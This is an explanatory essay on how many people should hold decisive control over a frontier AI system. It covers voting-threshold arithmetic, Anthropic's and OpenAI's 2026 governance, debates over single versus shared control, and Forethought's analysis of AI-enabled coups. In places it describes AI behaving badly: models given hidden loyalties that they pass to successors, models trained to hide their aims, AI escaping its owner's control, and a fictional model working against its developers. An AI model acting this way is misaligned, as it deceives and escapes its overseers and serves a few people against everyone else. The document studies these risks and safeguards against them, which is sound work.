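# How Many People Should Hold Decisive Control over a Frontier AI System

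## What decisive control is and who holds it now

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the computers and instructions that run it. A handful of companies build such systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. In each company, some person or group can have a model trained, change how it behaves, release it or shut it off, and some person or group can replace whoever makes those decisions.

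Decisive control is the power to make an AI system do something, or to stop it, against the wishes of everyone outside the controlling group. It is narrower than influence, which investors, regulators, customers and staff all have over what a company does with its models. A safety committee has decisive control over a release if it can halt it despite the chief executive's objection, but only influence if the chief executive can overrule it.

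The usual proposals give this power to one person, a small committee, or a broad body such as an assembly. The number matters because control can fail in several ways, and a change that guards against one failure often makes another more likely. Capture means control passes to someone its designers did not intend, through theft, pressure, collusion or appointment. An error is an honest wrong decision, either to act when one should not or to refuse when one should. Deadlock is a failure to decide because members disagree, stay away or have not yet been appointed. Lockout is the permanent loss of the ability to act because too few keys survive. A group that starts at a good size may also shrink as some members push out others. A ruling group is self-enforcing if no faction in it both can and wants to expel the rest.

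### The powers that control bundles together

Control of a frontier AI system includes at least six powers. They differ in how quickly someone can use them, how many other people must help and whether anyone can undo the result.

A training run takes chips, electricity and staff for weeks or months. Many people learn of it and have time to object, so even a single person with full authority to order one depends on others' cooperation. Changing a model's instructions is much quicker. Developers steer a finished model partly with text it receives before each conversation, and one employee with the right access can edit that text in minutes unless the company's systems require a second approval.

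Releasing a model lets outsiders use it. A company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access can withdraw that access later, but it cannot take back published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Access to the weights therefore gives power even to someone with no formal authority over the company, such as a thief. One defence is to encrypt the weights and divide the key by secret sharing, which splits it into shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing about it.

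Stopping a system can mean interrupting a training run, withdrawing a model from customers or switching off machines. A needless stop wastes money and may lose the company a lead over rivals, but failing to stop a system when necessary may do far more harm. This gives a company some reason to require fewer people to stop a system than to start one.

The power to replace the controllers underlies all of these. Someone who can dismiss a chief executive at will can eventually find another who will train, release or stop a model as told. The delay weakens this power, because people on their way out can resist, and staff and investors can take their side. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

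Each of these powers can require a different number of people. For example, a company with seven controllers could let any two of them stop a model, but require five to approve its release and all seven to approve publishing its weights.

### Winning sets and blocking sets

Under a k-of-n rule any k of n people can act together, so 3-of-5 means any three of five. A winning set is a group large enough to act without anyone else, and the smallest one has k people. A blocking set is a group large enough to prevent action. To find its smallest size, suppose that b people refuse. The n − b who remain can act only if they number at least k. The refusal therefore succeeds once n − b falls below k, which first happens at b = n − k + 1. The two sizes add up to

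k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1.

If a decision needs approval from k of n people, capture takes k people and blocking takes n − k + 1. These two numbers add up to n + 1 for any k, so with n fixed, raising k by one means that capture takes one more person and blocking takes one fewer.

| Rule | Smallest winning set | Smallest blocking set | Sum (n + 1) | Number of smallest winning sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
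| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 35 |

If one person controls the system, someone can take it over by bribing that person, and decisions stall when that person is ill. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two of three people must approve each decision, so the group can withstand one traitor or one absence, though not necessarily both at once. If all three must approve, a thief has to compromise all of them, but any one member can block a decision, and if one loses the only copy of a key, the whole group is locked out.

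The 3-of-7 rule is easier to capture in practice than 3-of-3. Both require three people, but a thief can choose among 35 trios under 3-of-7 and has only one under 3-of-3. Blocking a decision under 3-of-7 takes five people, which makes the group very hard to stall. But two separate trios fit inside a group of seven, so one could validly order a release while the other validly ordered its cancellation. A k-of-n rule prevents contradictory orders only when k is more than half of n, because any two winning sets then share a member.

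The only way to make both capture and blocking harder is to enlarge the group. If capture should take w people and blocking should take b, the group needs n = w + b − 1 members. Requiring three people for each takes a group of five, and requiring five for each takes a group of nine.

A separate rule for halting a model also changes how many people must accept its release. Suppose that any four of a company's seven directors can release a model and any two can later halt it. The model then stays in operation only while at least six directors refrain from halting it.

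### Formal and effective number

The formal number of people in control is how many must agree under the rules, while the effective number is how many independent people decide in practice. For example, a company might require three of five people to approve each release, while its chief executive hires, pays and can dismiss three of those five. The formal number is three, but if those three always vote as the chief executive wishes, the effective number is one. Anyone who gained control over the chief executive would then control every release decision.

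Overlap between bodies has a similar effect. If two boards of seven must both approve a decision by majority, approval takes eight people when the boards share no members. It takes only four when the same seven people sit on both, because the same four can carry both votes.

The effective number of people in control can also exceed the formal number. A chief executive with sole authority over releases still needs engineers to carry out an order, and the order fails if enough of them refuse. How much protection this gives depends on how many people the work requires and how easily the company can replace them. A charter is enough to establish the formal number, but estimating the effective number requires evidence about appointments, pay, shared sources of information and past votes.

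### Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became a listed company on November 19, 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated public purpose. Two special shares carry most of the power over who runs the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Neither share has any economic rights.

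One of them, the Class F share, belongs to a limited liability company whose initial members are the seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director whom the company's trust does not choose. Holders of the publicly traded Class A shares split the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any ...". New share issues cannot dilute the founders' percentage. When the founders vote together, public shareholders, however many there are, can neither pass nor block a measure that a simple majority decides.

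The seven founders decide by majority how their company votes, so four must agree while all seven remain. If no majority forms, Lichtenberg explains, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if the Class A shares split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way and the proposal passes. Disagreement among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the Class A holders, who include the founders themselves, with about 240 million shares each.

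The threshold falls as founders leave. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the requirement as a majority of the continuing founders, so seven founders need four votes, five need three, and three need two. The Class F share disappears only after there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. Shortly before that point, two people could therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. Once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms like these slow any attempt to replace a whole board.

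The other special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. In 2023, Anthropic described a trust of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. When it announced a new trustee in 2026, Anthropic added that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and are paid only for their time and service.

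Four trustees held seats in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists them as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer. Kahn mentions no rule that this move broke, but it bears on how independent of the company outsiders should assume the trustees are.

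Accounts differ on what the trustees can do besides choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. In 2023 the company described the trust as having a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives an example of such an action from the certificate of incorporation, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and supposes that the trustees would then act through their directors. Popular AI notes that the S-1 states that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy. The company's documents support the narrower reading, under which a trustee who dislikes a planned release has to persuade directors or replace them.

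A formal majority also depends on filling every seat, and Anthropic's board had a vacancy shortly before the listing. According to the seat-by-seat count that loops published on October 7, one of the trust's four seats was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not yet named a successor. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had chosen. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break ties, provided that he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. The vacancy had therefore reduced the trust's four-to-three majority to an even split, in which a director the trust had not appointed could cast the deciding vote. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

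Two irrevocable proxies concentrate votes further by letting the chief executive vote the shares of two charities. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found them among the exhibits to the S-1. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq rules also treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

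It is less clear who decides whether to release a particular model. In 2023 Anthropic expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence" about very powerful AI. According to Popular AI's reading of the S-1, the board supervises management, while executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say over a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit mandate that management defer to the board.

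### OpenAI and the founder-controlled companies

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the equity, but its power comes from a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker writes that the memorandum lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders, as shareholders, elect a minority of the board.

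OpenAI also has a clearer rule for releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. One person can therefore release a model unless the committee steps in. Stokel-Walker does not describe any power for the committee to order a release. The number of people needed to halt one depends on how many committee members must agree.

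The effective number is harder to establish, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but for those who sit on both boards, this would mean dismissing themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception because he serves only on the foundation's board. Another is Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but cautioned that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company governs itself because the law requires it to publish so little.

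| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing most directors | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven seats | OpenAI Foundation |
| Choosing the other directors | Co-founders, through 50.1% of the general vote | OpenAI Foundation |
| Deciding on a release | Executives under the board's supervision, with no clear rule on who has the final say | The chief executive or a designated alternative |
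| Halting a release against the chief executive's wishes | The board, through its authority over management | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

Special shares that keep votes with founders are common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have each long held a majority of the votes, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin have jointly at Alphabet, Google's parent company. When one person holds a majority, the election of directors becomes a 1-of-1 rule, whatever the size of the board. That person can choose who runs the company without going through a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation.

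### The fewest people who could direct Anthropic's board

Anthropic's trustees can appoint and remove four of the board's seven directors, which is a majority. Whoever controls the trustees' vote can in time fill those four seats with people who will vote as asked. The minimum number of people who could direct the board this way is therefore the number of trustees needed to win a trustee vote.

That number depends on the trustees' voting rule, which the trust agreement sets. The agreement was long confidential, but Rijo notes that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to the S-1. If the trustees decide by simple majority, which is an assumption here, the number is three. With all five seats full, it takes three trustees to act and three to block. With one seat empty and a majority of the remaining four required, it still takes three to act, but two can block because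 a tied vote fails.

Other plausible rules would raise or lower the figure. If three trustees make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, two could win a vote when only three attend. If decisions must be unanimous, capture would require every trustee in office, and any one of them could block a decision.

Three trustees would still need four directors to cooperate. Directors have their own legal duties and may refuse. The trustees would then have to remove them and recruit others, in full view of the founders, the staff and the market. But the same three trustees could entrench themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so if a simple majority decides, three allies could replace the other two within about a year. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

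Even a united trust may lack decisive control in the strict sense, because people outside it can take its powers away. The original terms let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow over time. If the Class F share counts towards it, no such majority can form without the founders, since everyone else together has 49.9%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the new documents that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, three trustees could direct the board only until the founders and employees combined against them,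 and the trust would gain full control once enough founders had left.

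## The case for one controller

A single controller is the easiest to capture or block, but people who favour one expect divided control to do more harm. Their oldest argument comes from the debate over the American presidency, and their newest is about how extremely powerful AI would change the person who owns it.

### Whether secure power makes rulers better

Seth Herd, who writes about keeping AI under human control, made the boldest case for a single controller in 2026, in a debate with a writer known as cousin_it. His argument concerns takeover-capable AI, meaning AI that could let its user seize control of the world, invent weapons that threaten humanity, or quickly build another AI that can. Herd thinks the first such systems will quite likely follow instructions rather than act on values of their own. If so, one person or a small group could hold more power than any ruler in history.

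Herd considers past rulers a poor guide to what such a person would do, because none of them was ever safe. A king who lost his throne risked torture and death, for his family as well as himself, and he could not do without his subjects' labour. Herd blames these pressures for most of the cruelty. Russian nobles in the last period of serfdom, for example, exploited their serfs mainly for income and treated them worst when facing ruin. (Herd's knowledge of the period comes entirely from asking two AI models, so the example carries little weight as evidence.)

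Ignorance caused much of the remaining damage. A Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did.

A ruler with an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would face none of these problems. Nobody could threaten such a ruler, the AI would give honest advice, and machines would do the work, so making everyone else rich would cost almost nothing. Herd also believes that most people are mildly well-meaning, wishing others more good than harm, and that the powerful are only modestly worse than average. Herd thinks such a ruler would probably become kinder and wiser over decades or centuries of safety.

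Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome, such as permanent rule by a sadist, at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. These figures are personal judgements, and Herd stresses how uncertain they are. Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it much better, and defends a single controller only as possibly the least bad choice if someone builds it anyway.

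cousin_it replies with the case of Leopold II, who ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time. He was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, which suggests that a ruler's behaviour depends on how much power he has over people more than on his character. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with robots would have no need to force anyone to collect it. But the early United States had no need of Native Americans' labour either, cousin_it points out, and that did not protect them. Herd's response is that settlers wanted their land.

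The Leopold comparison cannot settle the matter, because his two territories differed in two ways. A constitution and a parliament restrained him in Belgium but not in the Congo, where he also had a great deal of money to make.

The two also disagree about advice. cousin_it argues that rulers have always liked yes-men and will demand a yes-man AI, which would let them gradually come to see other people as less real. Herd replies that an AI capable of superhuman strategy must be very good at telling truth from fiction, and that it would flatter its owner only on request, which the owner would remember making. But Herd concedes that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that a ruler may well tell the AI to be flattering. This concession weakens Herd's case, which relies on honest advice to correct both the ruler's mistakes and the ruler's character.

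Even a ruler who means well could do great harm. cousin_it imagines one who forces gay people into conversion therapy, or who tries to remake human nature as the Soviet state hoped to. Herd expects such convictions to fade, since few people could hold a grudge for centuries. A commenter on the debate objected that the ruler might do something irreversible first. Suppose that on any given day the ruler has a small chance g of starting to grow wiser, and a small chance h of making a change that rules this out, such as altering their own mind. The chance that growth comes first is then

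g / (g + h).

If the two are equally likely, the chance is one half, however long the ruler lives. A longer life makes it more likely that one of them will happen, but does not affect which comes first.

Herd's argument also gives little reason to trust a single controller today. The heads of AI companies still have to worry about rivals, investors and governments, and Herd agrees that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. Herd expects the winner to start improving once nobody can challenge them, but by then nobody could replace a bad winner either.

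### One controller compared with many, and with a few

Herd and cousin_it exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month. Herd came to see that they had mostly been making separate points. cousin_it was arguing against putting an elite in charge of transformative AI, and Herd was arguing against giving everyone their own takeover-capable AI. These views are compatible. Both debaters would prefer no such AI, or one that acts on human morality instead of obeying its owner.

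Herd's case against universal access depends on how many people could each cause a catastrophe alone. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, this is about 10% for ten people and 63% for a hundred. It is also about 63% for a million people if p is one in a million.

cousin_it doubts that p would be as high as Herd fears, because defences improve along with weapons. Someone else's AI could cure an engineered virus, police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the largest weapons would be easy to detect. Herd answers that the defenders would have to succeed against every kind of weapon, including those that AI has yet to invent. Preventing people from developing them would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold the very power that universal access was supposed to spread.

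Herd has the stronger position here if the AI is capable of takeover, since a single weapon without a defence would be enough. For weaker systems, Herd also favours wide access. Much of Herd's fear is about AI that escapes its owner's control, which becomes more likely with each additional developer. Without that danger, Herd would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it.

The claim that one controller is better than a few is harder to defend, and it depends on how the few hold their power. They might be rivals who each own a takeover-capable AI, or they might share control of one. Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse the AI, independently of the others. A single controller then brings a 5% risk. With three rivals who can each act alone, the risk is about 14%. If the three share one AI under a 2-of-3 rule, at least two of them must be willing,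 and the risk falls to

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.7%.

The figure would be higher if the three had chosen one another as allies, because their intentions would then be related.

Herd prefers one controller to several rivals, who might attack one another out of fear. But Herd thinks a small cooperative group sharing one AI would probably be safer than one person, because an exceptionally bad member would not have full control. Herd also thinks a democratically directed group would be better still. The argument therefore supports keeping takeover-capable AI under a single person or group, but gives no reason to prefer one person to a cooperative group of three.

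### Speed, secrecy and blame

One argument for a single controller over a committee comes from *The Federalist 70* (1788), in which Alexander Hamilton defended the plan for a single American president against people who wanted to bind the office to a council. He argued that one person decides faster and keeps secrets better than several, and that every added member makes both harder.

Hamilton also expected members of a council to obstruct one another out of vanity. He thought people often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it, and that those who were consulted and disagreed feel honour-bound to defeat it. He considered the resulting delay worthwhile in a legislature, where argument can improve a law and restrain the majority, but saw no such benefit once a decision had to be carried out.

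One of Alexander Hamilton's weightiest objections to an executive council was that its members can blame one another for bad decisions. A leader who shares power can always claim that the council overruled him, and outsiders can rarely check. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and when they made scandalous appointments, each blamed the other, so the public could not tell whom to punish.

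Hamilton also denied that a small group is safer against abuse than one person. He thought a clever leader could unite a council of six to twelve people, the sizes then under discussion. He believed such a council would be more dangerous than one man, because its members could pool their influence while each attracted less suspicion. His example was the decemvirs, ten magistrates who usurped power in ancient Rome. He thought a group protects liberty only when it is large enough to make collusion difficult. Anthropic's board has seven seats and its group of founders has seven members, so both fall within the range he distrusted.

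The argument that one person can decide faster than a group is strongest for stopping an AI system that is doing harm, and weak for decisions about a training run that lasts months. The case for letting one president order the use of nuclear weapons also rests on how little time there might be to decide.

Hamilton's point about blame bears directly on releases. Outsiders know whom to hold responsible for one at OpenAI, but not at Anthropic.

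American courts still use this reasoning. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling overturned a precedent and probably ends similar job protection at other agencies run by commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Chief Justice John Roberts cited Hamilton's warning about a leader subject to the control of his counsellors (quoted in The Daily Signal, *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*). But the judges were deciding what the Constitution requires, so their ruling is not evidence that control by one person leads to better decisions.

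Hamilton's case for a single executive depends on being able to remove that person. He wanted a large legislature alongside the president, and he considered dependence on the people necessary for safety. He approved of a council in Britain, where nobody could hold the king to account, because someone would at least answer for the advice the king received. A founder who holds a majority of a company's votes is more like that king than the president, because the other shareholders cannot vote the founder out.

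### A founder whom nobody can outvote

Founders of technology companies defend their control by arguing instead that a company with a long-term purpose is under constant pressure from investors, customers and staff, and that a majority may eventually give in. When Google went public in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told prospective shareholders that giving the founders extra votes would protect the company's long-term plans from market pressure for quick results. Mark Zuckerberg has said that if he had not held voting control of Facebook in 2006, he would probably have been fired for refusing to sell it to Yahoo.

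At an AI company, more could be at stake than a sale. If a new model seemed dangerous and rivals were about to release theirs, directors and shareholders might all want to release it anyway. A founder they could not outvote could still refuse. A committee might also refuse, but only as long as enough members held firm, and all of them would be under pressure at once.

The Facebook example is less persuasive than it sounds. Facebook became worth far more than Yahoo offered, and we hear about such successes more often because founders who used their votes to reject good advice have less reason to talk about it.

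Protecting a mission also takes less power than founders usually keep. A founder can stop others from abandoning it with a veto over releases or over changes to the company's charter. That makes the founder a blocking set of one, without the power of a winning set of one to order a release alone. If a founder with full voting control abandons the mission, nobody else can save it. Anthropic's arrangement partly avoids this problem, because no single founder controls the founders' joint vote.

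### When leaders no longer need other people

The main objection to a single controller is that AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing other people to carry out their orders. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, just as the head of an AI company depends on engineers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, one of its three authors, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, why people's refusal to cooperate has mattered so much. A military coup succeeds when enough soldiers come to believe that it already has, which is why plotters seize radio stations and announce victory. The new rulers then need everybody else to keep the country running. In Ghana, a military government gave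 up power after discontent spread through much of society. Davidson argued that a US president who wanted to seize power would get little help from soldiers, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Robots need not have this loyalty, and a plotter would not have to control all of them. Davidson thought that 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

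Forethought identifies three risk factors and recommends safeguards against each.

| Risk factor | How it could lead to a seizure of power | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Military or government systems obey the head of state even when an order is illegal | Train AI to follow the law; divide command so that no one person directs enough military AI for a coup |
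| Secret loyalties | An executive has AI researchers build a hidden allegiance into new models, which pass it on to their successors | Independent audits of models, training data and code; several suppliers for military AI; security that also binds senior executives |
| Exclusive access to powerful abilities | A few people use superhuman hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else has | Disclosure of what models can do; access for several independent overseers; records of who uses the models and for what |

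The dangers reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Managers reject further ethical limits because these would slow the work. If the chief executive later asks the AI to build secret loyalties into the next model, it complies because no law forbids it, whereas a human engineer might have refused or told a journalist.

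Several of the safeguards require more than one person to agree. Forethought recommends strong, independent company boards, approval by several people before anyone can use a model without its usual restrictions, and different human teams for different stages of development. It also advises governments against merging AI development into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It argues that they would still help, because some depend on contracts with outsiders and many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose.

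Forethought starts from a claim about the past, that rulers have always depended on other people, but much of the rest of its argument is forecast. All three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. Forethought considered it plausible that AI would surpass top human experts within five or ten years. It calculated that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI was by then as efficient as the human brain. It also expected the number of leading AI projects to shrink.

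AI has advanced a great deal since Forethought wrote, so the gap in ability is now smaller. The forecasts about use are less certain because they depend on what governments decide. By 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought described the deception as basic and easy to discover.

Davidson told Filan that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that two steps would both have to happen, each with a probability of perhaps 40%, which gives 16%. He added that the total might be higher, because either a company or the government could attempt a coup.

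Herd and Forethought both expect rulers to stop needing other people. Herd's argument depends on this, because a ruler who needs nobody's labour has no reason to exploit anyone. Forethought expects it to leave people with no way to resist. There is no historical test of Herd's view, because no ruler has ever been so independent, but there are many cases of subjects and allies refusing to obey a ruler, and sometimes removing one.

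The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. A company that adopts Forethought's safeguards loses some productivity if Herd is right. But if it follows Herd, and Herd is wrong about the person in charge, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.

Forethought's advice on access falls between Herd's single ruler and AI for everyone. Forethought would make most abilities public but limit the dangerous ones, such as advanced weapons research, to several independent bodies that can watch one another. These bodies would include auditors and representatives of both the legislature and the executive. Forethought strongly recommends against giving any one actor sole access to the dangerous abilities.

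## The case for a small committee

A committee of roughly three to twenty people can outvote one bad or mistaken member. It is also small enough to learn the facts, keep a secret and meet at short notice. People who favour this arrangement accept much of Hamilton's case for speed and secrecy, but they do not want everything to depend on one person's character.

### What a few more people add

Seth Herd defends a single controller but thinks that roughly averaging the wishes of a few people would remove most of the risk of one terrible person's values shaping the future. Herd's condition is that the AI must be reliable enough that no member could gain from a power struggle.

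How the committee combines its members' wishes also matters. Suppose five members score a cruel policy, with positive numbers for approval. Four give it −4 and a sadist gives it +10. The average is −1.2, so the committee rejects the policy. If the scale has no upper limit and the sadist gives it +100, the average rises to 16.8 and the policy passes. In a majority vote, the sadist would lose four to one no matter how strongly he or she wanted the policy.

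A committee also lowers the risk of deliberate misuse. If each person again has an independent 5% chance of being willing, the risk under a 3-of-5 rule is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The risk is 5% with one controller, 0.7% under a 2-of-3 rule and 0.02% under a 4-of-7 rule, so the first few people bring most of the benefit. (Honest mistakes are a separate matter, on which there are experiments.)

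Each extra member also leaves less time for the others to speak and makes a leak more likely. In an hour's meeting, five people can speak for twelve minutes each, but twenty people get only three. If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five members and 33% with twenty. A body of several hundred would almost certainly leak. These are reasons to stop at about twenty, although nothing changes abruptly at that number.

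### The board that OpenAI's founders could not agree on

OpenAI's founders had a small committee in mind from the beginning. In November 2015, Sam Altman described one to Elon Musk in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote, so the three insiders could have outvoted the other two members. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

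By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating with Musk, their largest backer, over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own most of the equity and be chief executive. In early September, Greg Brockman, another founder, discussed the planned board with Shivon Zilis, a go-between. They understood the proposal to give Musk three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more, so he would hold more than a quarter of the seats on any board with fewer than 12 members.

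On the night of September 12, Musk asked Sutskever for four seats instead of three. The first round of investors, mostly Musk himself, would appoint those four directors. Common shareholders would elect three more, at first Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Later investors and independent directors would bring the total to 12, or "probably more like 16" if the board was really going to decide the fate of the world. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly.

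On a board of 16, Musk's four seats would carry 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. His appointees and the other three founders would together have seven votes, two short of a majority. The nine newcomers could outvote them if they stayed united, and Musk accepted that in such a case his side should probably lose.

Membership followed a stricter rule. The board could add or remove a director only if all but one of its 16 existing directors agreed. A director facing removal would presumably vote against it, and would then need only one ally to block it.

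The same rule would have applied while the board was still small, when Musk's four seats counted for much more.

| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four | Votes needed for a majority | Extra votes the four would need | Votes needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 44% | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | 5 | 15 |

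With only Musk's four appointees and the three other founders on the board, his side could win any ordinary vote. It would lose that power as soon as an eighth director joined, but adding one required six of the seven votes, so any two of Musk's appointees could prevent it. The interim period therefore mattered more than the final size of 16, because Musk could have stopped the board from growing at all.

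On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the founders should not adopt rules that would let Musk become a dictator if they could choose rules that prevented it. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual, so a threat to quit would no longer restrain him.

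Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others either left or firmly committed to the non-profit.

When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, the two sides still disagreed about his intentions. Musk testified that he had at first sought four of seven seats, but that his control would have shrunk as the company took on shareholders (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him*). He gave the example of Tesla, where he once had a majority stake and now holds about 15%. OpenAI replied that he had never given any assurance that his control would shrink. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk had refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. Altman also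 recalled that when the founders asked what would happen to that control after Musk died, Musk said he had not thought about it much, but maybe he should pass it to his children.

Altman and Musk each had a lawsuit to win, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original structure, so the verdict is not evidence of what Musk would have done with the board. Still, the objection to his proposal does not depend on his motives, because in his own email he proposed both the initial control and the rule that could have preserved it. The founders could have removed the danger by filling the outside seats before the board took power, or by setting a date on which Musk's extra votes lapsed without anyone's consent.

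### The Oversight Committee in AI 2027

AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story, gives a committee of this size control over superhuman AI. Researchers at OpenBrain, the fictional company leading the field, find signs that their newest model is working against them. The US government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee that includes the company's leaders and several government employees.

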